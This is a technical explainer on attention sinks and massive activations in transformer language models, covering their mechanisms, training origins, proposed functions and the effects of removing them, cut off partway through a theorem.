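# Attention Sinks, Massive Activations and the Cost of Removing Them from Language Models

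## What are attention sinks and massive activations, and why remove them?

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns that appear inside most language models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of which word it represents. A massive activation is a single internal value hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. In standard models, both patterns emerge during training without anyone designing them. They look like faults and cause practical problems, and engineers have found several ways to remove them. Researchers disagree about whether a model loses anything as a result. Their disagreement bears on the larger question of whether training a model to be easier to understand internally makes it lose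 abilities that the usual tests don't measure.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each of its vectors has 4,096 entries, or dimensions. The vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because the blocks add to it instead of overwriting it, a large number that one block adds stays there until a later block cancels it.

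Attention moves information between tokens. The work falls to several heads in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 2 7B. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*. Each comparison gives a score *s*, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

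$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are all positive and must sum to one, so the head has to assign weight even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for this weight, since every later token can attend to it.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It passes the vector through large weight matrices with a nonlinear function in between.

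Before either block reads the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales the vector. Most current models use RMSNorm, which, leaving aside a learned weight for each dimension, is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and ‖*h*‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a vector with four entries, all equal to 1. RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. Now raise the first entry to 100, and the output is roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02): one large entry has shrunk the other three fiftyfold. Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry first.

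After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A rise of 0.01 in loss raises perplexity by about one percent. Because the loss is an average, a model can get much worse on rare inputs without much change in either number.

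### Three patterns and one measure

GPT-2 has a strong attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran the smallest version of the model on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In the eight layers they studied, tokens in the second half of a passage gave on average 56 percent of their attention to the first position. If attention were spread evenly, the first position would get between 2.5 and 5 percent. When the researchers erased the first token's identity and left only its position, the average stayed at 56 percent.

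*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues (2024), gives a working definition of a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the layer's output. In one layer's output from Llama 2 7B for a short sentence, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Only four of about 40,000 values met this definition. They were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

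A residual sink is a fixed dimension of the residual stream that is unusually large for nearly all tokens, not only the first. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, named it in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. Qwen3-235B shows all three patterns. The first token draws heavy attention from nearly every other token (an attention sink), and its vector exceeds 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423 (massive activations). Dimension 1423 is also persistently large for most other tokens (a residual sink).

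"Outlier" covers both massive activations and residual sinks, but the two don't always occur in the same dimension, or even in the same model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B that are large across many tokens, and none of them held massive activations. In Qwen3-235B, however, dimension 1423 has both. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no massive activations.

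Comparing models takes a number for how common attention sinks are, and the usual one is the sink ratio. Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, compute it on texts of *T* = 64 tokens. For each head, they average the attention that each position *k* receives from all positions *t*:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{tk}$$

A head counts as a sink head if any position in the first half of the text receives average attention above 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that are sink heads. By comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first position an average of about 0.07.

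*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, by Gu, Pang and colleagues, introduced the measure and counted only the first position. By that stricter count, Llama 3 8B has a ratio of 99 percent and GPT-2 XL has 77 percent. The 7B baseline model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained has a ratio of 46 percent by the looser count, and 63 percent when trained on twice as much data, so figures from differently trained models can't be compared directly. The ratio measures where a head's attention weight goes, not how much a sink contributes to the head's output.

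### How researchers found them

The first signs came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a marker that closes each passage of text. If attention had been spread evenly, the separator would have received about 1/64 of it. One head linked direct objects to their verbs, but it attended mostly to the separator when the word was not a noun. Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to the separator amounts to doing nothing. In support, they found that from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to the separator barely affected the model's predictions.

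Two years later, in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) also found outliers, while studying how much of a model can be deleted. Deleting a good deal of a transformer usually does little harm. But the base version of BERT had two dimensions, 308 and 381, where setting 48 normalization weights to zero raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 weights in other, randomly chosen dimensions raised it only to 2.31.

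The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of work on long conversations. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of past tokens. Keeping only the recent ones saves memory, but the paper showed that the model then predicts text very badly. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book-length text, compared with 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the loss of their meaning can hardly explain the failure. Xiao and colleagues argued that because softmax weights must sum to one, a head has to put any weight it does not need on some token, and the first tokens are available to all later ones.

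Mingjie Sun and colleagues then connected the two lines of work by showing that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry massive activations. Interest has grown quickly since. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes a shift from using sinks in 2023 to explaining them in 2024 and designing models without them from 2025 on.

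### Why people want them gone

The most pressing motive is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The standard method divides a value *x* by a step size *s*, rounds it, adds an integer offset *z* and clips the result to the range that *b* bits allow:

$$x_q = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(x/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\big)$$

Four bits give sixteen levels, which must reach as far as the largest value. *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few extreme values therefore force a large step size on all the others. The Llama 2 7B figures illustrate a worst case. Sixteen levels between 0 and 2,622 are about 175 apart, so everything below 87 rounds to zero, including the tenth-largest value in that layer's output, 45.7. Practical quantizers reduce the problem by using separate step sizes for separate groups of values, but the same kind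 of damage remains. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) describes values that were distinct at full precision collapsing into the same few levels.

Engineers can also work around outliers in a finished model. Wang and colleagues rotate the vectors so that the outlier falls into a single dimension, then absorb it into the offset *z*. Outliers stay in the same dimensions from token to token, so *OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes those few dimensions at 16 bits and the rest at 4. Such methods weaken the case for removing outliers during training, but they add steps each time the model runs. These methods are still needed for newer models, since *OCGQuant* (2026) reports outliers in every Llama 3 and Qwen3 model tested, with the most extreme values in Qwen3.

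Outliers can also be too large for a number format to represent. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 went past 65,536, the limit of the common 16-bit format float16, which led to infinite values and undefined gradients.

Sinks also make attention weights harder to interpret for researchers who study how models compute their answers. These researchers can use the weights to see how much one token counts in updating another. But value vectors at sink tokens tend to be small, so most of the weight can go to a token that adds little to the result, while the links that matter show up faintly on the attention map. One remedy is to ignore such tokens, as Clark and colleagues did with BERT's special markers when they scored its heads on grammar, although they report that this changed most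 scores very little.

Normalization is harder to set aside. If blocks only added to the residual stream, an analyst could split a prediction into one contribution per block. But normalization divides by the vector's length, which makes every contribution depend on all the others, and where there is an outlier, it largely determines that length. In the GPT-2 study, Ran-Milo and colleagues approximated the first layer's effect on the signal for the first position using only the layer's feed-forward block. The approximation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with that block's actual output, where 1 means the same direction, but a median of 0.76 with the output of the whole layer, including normalization and attention. The drop gives an idea of the size of the problem, though it does not separate the effect of normalization from that of attention.

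Su and colleagues also blame sinks for hallucination and poor robustness. But their survey covers a large body of work that relies on sinks, mostly to run models efficiently on long texts, so not everyone wants to remove them.

### Three interventions and three readings

Experiments on these patterns fall into three kinds, and much confusion comes from treating the result of one as the answer to another.

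Ablation overwrites part of a trained model, either with zero (zero ablation) or with the part's average value (mean ablation). It shows whether this model relies on the pattern, but it cannot show that a model had to develop it, because the later layers have adapted to the outlier and zero is a value they never received in training. The replacement value matters a great deal. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that zeroing four massive activations broke Llama 2 7B, while setting them to their averages left it unharmed.

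Suppression means training a model under a limit or penalty that keeps the pattern from forming, without providing a substitute. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, capped the values in the residual stream throughout training. This approach tests whether training can find another way to reach the same performance.

Replacement means training a model with an added component that can do the job the pattern is thought to do. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by a learned, input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, which can effectively switch a head off. A learned sink is a trainable constant in the softmax denominator, which absorbs attention that would otherwise go to real tokens. Qwen3-Next uses gates and GPT-OSS uses learned sinks. If the pattern fades and performance holds, the added component has probably taken over whatever the pattern was doing.

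Some designs don't fit neatly into either of the last two descriptions. For example, an extra normalization layer at the output of each block limits how large values can grow, which looks like suppression, but it also gives the model a new rescaling step. How we classify such a design can affect what we conclude from it.

There are three competing interpretations of the evidence. The first is that the model uses the outliers for necessary computation, so removing them harms it. The most dramatic support comes from ablation studies, beginning with one in which Kovaleva and colleagues damaged BERT by disabling 48 weights.

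Another view is that attention sinks and massive activations are by-products of the architecture. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that the two occur together because of where standard transformers place their normalization layers, and that training can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. But they also describe attention sinks as a learned substitute for gating, so "by-product" fits massive activations better than it fits sinks.

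Qiu and colleagues take a position between these. They argue that a transformer must be able to rescale its internal signals, and that it develops outliers when it has no better way to do so. Adding a gate shrinks the outliers.

Under all three readings, ablating outliers can hurt a model trained with them, so ablation alone does little to distinguish the readings. Their predictions differ when outliers are suppressed or replaced during training. If the outliers are a by-product, suppressing them should do no harm. If only their function matters, suppressing them should hurt the model unless something else performs that function. If the outliers themselves are needed, even a model with a replacement should perform worse in some way, though not necessarily in average loss.

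## How does a trained model produce them?

In Llama and Qwen models, the massive activation comes before the attention sink. An early layer gives the first token a few enormous values, and normalization then makes that token's vector almost the same in every text. Many heads have learned queries that match this vector, so they attend to the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced these steps in seven such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers have since disputed some of the details, and GPT-2 forms a sink through a different mechanism.

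### Why the first token is different

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it gives itself a weight of exactly 1 in every head. Its query and key make no difference. The attention block then simply multiplies the token's normalized vector *h* by a fixed matrix, which combines each head's value matrix with the output matrix that returns the result to the residual stream:

$$\text{Attention}(h) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O^{\top} W_V^{\top}\, h$$

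The first token of every text goes through this same linear map. At later positions, the output is a blend of several tokens' value vectors that changes with the text. The map's output still differs from word to word, so training has to shape the map to give almost any word a component in one particular direction, which the next step amplifies.

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) work out why the model can detect the difference. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a head averages them. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of α with some common direction, and call the attention weights *p*. The expected squared length of the head's output is then

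$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position, the sum and the length are both 1. With α = 0.5 and ten equally weighted tokens, the sum is 0.1 and the length is about 0.57. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. But it is still 0.82 at the second token, so length alone would barely distinguish the first two tokens. Direction probably matters more. No other token dilutes the first token's output, so it points in a more consistent direction from text to text.

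*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) provides causal evidence for this step. Peng and colleagues report that they could turn a token in the middle of a text into a sink just by blocking it from attending to anything before it. Raising the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but merely lengthening its vector did not.

Full stops and line breaks can reach a similar state later in the text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters nearly line up with the learned weights of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually large. In several heads in the early layers, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, so it is almost as isolated as a first token.

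### How one block creates the massive activation

The feed-forward blocks in these models compute

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Where it returns its input almost unchanged, the block multiplies one linear function of *h* by another, which makes the output quadratic in *h*. In the dimensions that carry massive activations, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that a single term dominates:

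$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here *s* is a unit vector and λ is a large constant for dimension *k*. If the component of *h* along *s* grows tenfold, the output grows a hundredfold. The affected dimensions share nearly the same *s*, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along *s*, so they don't produce these large values.

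The amplification happens in layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and in layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. To test how much it depends on the word, the researchers put every item in each model's vocabulary in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items developed massive activations, and the lowest share in any of the seven models was 98.4 percent. The same items rarely developed them later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. So within these two model families, position matters far more than the word.

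Most later layers change the affected dimensions by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activation. The activation therefore stays in the residual stream until the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B, adds a value of about the same size and opposite sign.

Any layer in between could in principle do the same. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) explains that none does because the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, and those at the entrance to the feed-forward block, barely respond to the massive activation, even though every layer keeps adding a little to it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that replace most attention layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and has no softmax. When only one layer in 25 uses full attention, the first token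 has isolated peaks just before the full-attention layers. As full attention becomes more common, the peaks join up and approach the usual plateau. This suggests that massive activations persist in standard models partly because every layer uses full attention.

### From massive activation to attention sink

Before the next attention block computes its keys, RMSNorm rescales the token's vector. Take two different tokens in a model with four dimensions, both with an entry of 1,000 in the first:

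| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RMSNorm | (1000, 2, −1, 3) | (1000, −3, 4, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) | (2.000, −0.006, 0.008, 0.002) |

Both outputs are nearly (2, 0, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.99997. If the first entry were 1 instead of 1,000, the outputs would be (0.52, 1.03, −0.52, 1.55) and (0.38, −1.15, 1.54, 0.38), with a cosine similarity of −0.30. The massive activation therefore makes the two tokens almost indistinguishable after RMSNorm. RMSNorm also shrinks the massive activation itself, because no entry in its output can exceed the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B.

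A head computes a key by multiplying the normalized vector by its key matrix. For both tokens in the example, the result is about twice one row of that matrix. Real models have a few such dimensions instead of one, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually vary along only one or two of the 128 directions in a head. A head can therefore learn queries that match these keys in any text. Because an entry of the normalized vector can be as large as 64, it can yield a sizeable key even when the matrix's weights for it are small, which makes it easier to see how such a matrix could still produce a sink.

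In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to one another's keys. A modest gap in scores is enough to give the first token most of the attention. If its score is 5 higher than those of 63 other tokens, which are all equal, it receives about 70 percent. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and attention depends more on content. The evidence for this last step is thinner than for the earlier ones, since it rests largely on a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in two representative heads. The order of events does fit, though. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump at the same point, around layer 2.

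### A single dimension or a single layer?

The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU returns its input nearly unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models and concluded that only Llama 2 7B roughly meets this condition. At the first token, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.30 in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team.

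Mao and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, a large value in one fixed dimension of the input to the amplifying block. In Llama 3.2 1B this is dimension 894, where the first token of a random text had a value of 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. The block turned this input into activations of around 400. To rule out an effect of meaning, they fed the block random vectors. Moving the largest entry into dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not.

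Their derivation still gives quadratic growth, but it doesn't need the disputed assumption. When one input *x* is very large, SiLU either leaves each intermediate value almost unchanged or reduces it to nearly zero, and the output grows as *x*² times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, that vector is almost exactly one column of the block's output matrix, and this column already has the shape of a massive activation. This account changes only the formula for the amplifying block, not the rest of the chain.

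Dimension 894 also affects the sink. In ten ordinary sentences, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. When the researchers set the token's value in this dimension to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46 percent. But the share stayed near 89 percent at every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. Other tokens also have values near zero in this dimension but form no massive activations, so something else in the first token's vector must help sustain its sink.

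Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer in each of ten models, ranging from layer 2 in Mistral 7B to layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. They attribute the activations partly to the normalization layer just before the feed-forward block. Its largest learned weights fall on dimensions where the first token is already strong, so the token enters the block with large values on those dimensions. When they removed the normalization layer, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers, then faded.

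That second result seems to conflict with the paper's title, since other layers could apparently start a massive activation too. Researchers also disagree on which layer does so. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Peng and colleagues found that the first token in the same model had a large and stable vector after two layers. Shangwen Sun and colleagues list two amplifying blocks for Qwen2.5 7B. It is therefore safer to say that massive activations arise in one or a few early layers than in a single layer.

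### Other routes to a sink

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed how these combine. Part of the attention score for token *j* is the dot product of the query bias and the key of *j*, which is the same whichever token is attending.

The first position gets by far the largest bonus. The first layer's feed-forward block turns its position vector into a signal with massive activations in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most later heads, the query bias and key matrix together give these same dimensions a large weight. The researchers tested the circuit by changing one part at a time in the trained model:

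| Change | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 2% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 4% |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 56% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large dimensions | 37% |
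| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 56% |

Comparing the two swaps shows that later layers respond to the signal only after the feed-forward block has transformed it. This circuit doesn't fully explain the attention to the first position, since a quarter of the attention still goes there without any query biases.

None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that many models with strong sinks have no query biases, and that other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without position encodings. They conclude that training produces sinks using whatever components are available. If so, a fix that targets one component may fail in a different architecture.

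In both Llama and GPT-2, an early feed-forward block gives the first token massive activations in a few dimensions, which largely determine its key. The two circuits differ in what identifies the first position and in how queries come to give it high attention scores. Some models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained with other normalization schemes differ more sharply from Llama, because they kept their sinks after losing most of their massive activations.

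Mistral 7B is another exception, because its sink depends on a special marker that opens each text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of heads with a sink at the first position dropped from 87 to 2 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it lowered the share only from 94 to 89 percent, with almost no change from the third layer on. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The first token soon drops out of range, so training is less likely to produce a sink tied to position.

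Sinks may form even without softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state. By a measure analogous to attention weights, the first token's share grows with depth and dominates the final layers. But Ran-Milo and colleagues cite an earlier study of Mamba models as reporting little or no sink.

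### Why training creates massive activations

The chain describes what happens when a trained model processes a text. It doesn't explain why training produces such large values, especially since normalization removes their size before any block uses them. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for an explanation in the gradients, the signals used in training to change each number so as to reduce the loss.

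A token's value vector affects the loss through every later token that attends to it. Its gradient is therefore a weighted sum,

$$\nabla_{v_j} L = \sum_{t \ge j} a_{tj}\, g_t$$

where *g* is the gradient at the attention output of token *t*. If most tokens attend to the first one, their gradients pile up there, an effect that Chen and Yao call a gradient sink. They observed it in two Llama-style models that they trained from scratch, with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. Gradients for keys and values peaked sharply at the first token, and the peak was several times higher for values.

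RMSNorm can relieve this pressure because it divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of its input. A vector a thousand times larger passes back roughly a thousandth of the gradient. On this account, the sink concentrates gradients on the first token during training and the massive activation grows in response, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

To test the idea, Chen and Yao gave the model another way to reduce these gradients. Their modification, V-scale, replaces each value vector *v* with

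$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

where *C* is a positive constant that each head learns. A vector with a squared length of 9*C* keeps nine tenths of its length, while one with a squared length of *C*/9 keeps only a tenth. Most of the gradient shrinks by the same factor. Since sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, V-scale mainly affects them, and the formula for the attention weights stays as it was.

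Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, which became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's vector was clearly smaller than in the standard models, and the largest drop was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, where massive activations originate. Validation loss was slightly lower. The gradient account predicts this, but V-scale also reduces the sink's contribution to the output, so something other than the gradients could be responsible. The models were also small, and their massive activations shrank without vanishing. The theory has a gap too, because training reduces the loss, not the size of the gradients. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why massive activations are useful once a gradient sink exists, but not fully how training arrives at them.

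In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations in nine Pythia models, whose developers had released 154 snapshots of each model's training. None of the models had massive activations at the start. In the middle layers, the activations grew quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and were still growing when training ended at step 143,000. In the first few layers and the last one or two, they usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined.

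*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that the gradient account predicts neither the peak nor the decline, because it gives only a minimum size for the activation. The paper attributes the growth to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because when Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a 7B model without it, the largest activation reached 12,275, compared with 3,818 in the standard model.

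Sinks also take time to form. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked the training of a model with the architecture of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. With gated attention, it stayed much lower throughout, so the gate prevents a strong sink from forming.

Attention sinks can become much more common with more training data. Peng and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, a common amount for that size. At that point, 36 percent of heads had a sink at the first position if training texts began with a special marker, and 10 percent if they did not. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 77 and 80 percent. An experiment that compares a sink-free design with a standard model after 20 billion tokens may therefore use a baseline whose sinks have only partly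 formed.

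## What do attention sinks do for the model?

Attention sinks become more common as training continues, which suggests that they may help the model. The best-supported proposal is that a sink lets an attention head do nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Researchers have also suggested that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together, that they label groups of tokens, and that they help some heads concentrate on nearby text. These proposals are compatible, and two sinks in the same model may well do different jobs.

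### A way for a head to do nothing

Many attention heads do a specialized job that is only occasionally needed. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites two examples from earlier research. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the special marker at the start of the text. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

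Softmax makes it hard for such a head to contribute nothing. Suppose a head is updating the third token of a text, and the first three tokens have the value vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). If none of them is relevant, they all get the same score, say 0, and each receives a third of the weight. The head then outputs (2, 2), an average of irrelevant information. Lowering all three scores to −100 would leave the weights at one third each, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

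Now suppose the first token is a sink with a score of 5 and a value vector of (0.1, 0):

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink, nothing relevant | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (2, 2) |
| Sink, nothing relevant | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.12, 0.04) |
| Sink, third token relevant | 5, 0, 10 | 0.007, 0.000, 0.993 | (2.98, 2.98) |

With the sink, the head's output is more than 20 times smaller when nothing is relevant. But when the third token gets a score of 10, the head passes on that token's value almost unchanged. The sink's score acts as a threshold that other tokens' scores have to exceed. Interpretability researchers have found a small, readable circuit that uses a sink this way.

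This works only if the sink token has a small value vector, which it usually does. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are also short. A short key can still get a high score, because the score depends on the angle between the key and the query as well as on their lengths. For the same query, a key of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores higher than a key of length 10 with a similarity of 0.1.

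A small value vector still adds something to the output. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, examined this in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video and audio as well as text. They split a head's output into the part that comes from the set of sink tokens *S* and the part that comes from all other tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin S} a_{ij} v_j$$

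If most tokens give the sink a similar weight, the first sum is nearly the same for all of them and acts like a constant that the head adds to their outputs. Yoo and colleagues suspect that this constant is useful in itself. When they rotated the head outputs of other tokens toward the sink's value vector, accuracy on a test of audio-visual hallucinations rose from 80.1 to 80.8 percent on one part and from 75.4 to 75.7 percent on another. These gains are too small to show whether the constant is useful.

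In another experiment, Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sink's keys to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent on one video benchmark and from 54.1 to 48.6 percent on another. They conclude that the sink's keys carry meaningful information. But we would expect a drop even if the sink only let heads do nothing, because the idle heads would then have to spread their attention over tokens with content.

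Ruscio et al. (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, argue that sinks also give the model a stable coordinate system for the vectors of all other tokens, and that how the model encodes positions affects which kind of system develops. This and the no-op account could both be true, since a token that is the same in every text suits both purposes. But the no-op account has more direct evidence, because models with gated attention, where a head can switch itself off, form few sinks.

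### A brake on over-mixing

An idle head that still produced output would cause a minor problem in one layer, but the effect could be much worse over many layers. Each attention block adds a blend of other tokens' vectors to each token's own vector. Too much blending, called over-mixing, makes the tokens so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart.

A simplified model shows how quickly attention can make token vectors alike. In this model, every layer adds half the average of all token vectors to each token. The average grows by half in each layer, while the differences between tokens stay the same size. After 32 layers, those differences are about 430,000 times smaller relative to the average. If a sink with a value vector of zero takes 90 percent of the attention, the average of the other tokens grows by only 5 percent per layer, and after 32 layers their differences are only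 4.8 times smaller relative to the average. Doubling the number of layers squares both factors, so deeper models should need a sink more.

Long texts should also make the problem worse. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the newest token gets a tenth of the attention at position 10 but only a ten-thousandth at position 10,000. Neighboring tokens late in a long text therefore receive almost identical updates. Large language models tend to be deep and to handle long texts, so if this explanation is right, they should rely heavily on sinks.

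An experiment on Gemma 7B supports the basic idea. Changing the input vector of the second token also changes the vectors of other tokens throughout the model. The change spreads less when the text starts with its usual opening marker, which serves as the sink, because the marker draws attention away from the altered token.

A text without the marker is unusual for a model trained with one, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such models perform substantially worse when the marker is missing. Some of the extra spread in this experiment could therefore come from the unfamiliar input. More stable vectors are also not always better. Attention is useful because it lets one word change how the model represents others, and a sink that blocked all mixing would prevent this.

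The prediction about text length did not hold up well in the 7B models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained. The share of heads that were sink heads was 42.1 percent with a maximum training length of 256 tokens, 46.3 percent with 1,024 and 46.0 percent with 4,096. If sinks exist mainly to limit mixing, a sixteenfold increase in length should probably have made a bigger difference. However, these percentages were measured on texts of only 64 tokens, so they could miss sinks that grow stronger only in long texts.

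*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the idea to massive activations, arguing that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. One of its interventions is consistent with this. Suppressing massive activations entirely can weaken the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector restores them. A sink limits mixing well only if it adds little to other tokens itself, and removing its value vector ensures this without massive activations.

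### A task that requires a sink

The evidence so far shows that sinks can be useful, but a model might be able to get the same result without them. Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model has no alternative to sinks for one simple task.

The input is a sequence of at least four vectors. In each, three entries indicate whether the token is the first one, a trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining entries hold random content, except in the first token, where they are zero. The trigger appears once, at a random position *j* after the first. At that position the model has to output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the first token. Everywhere else, it has to output zero:

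$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a stripped-down version of what the apostrophe head seems to do, which is to act on a signal and otherwise stay silent.

The main theorem covers models with a single layer of softmax attention. Choose any small numbers ε and δ. Then there is an error level η such that every model whose worst-case error is at most η satisfies

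$$\Pr\big(a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \ne j\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

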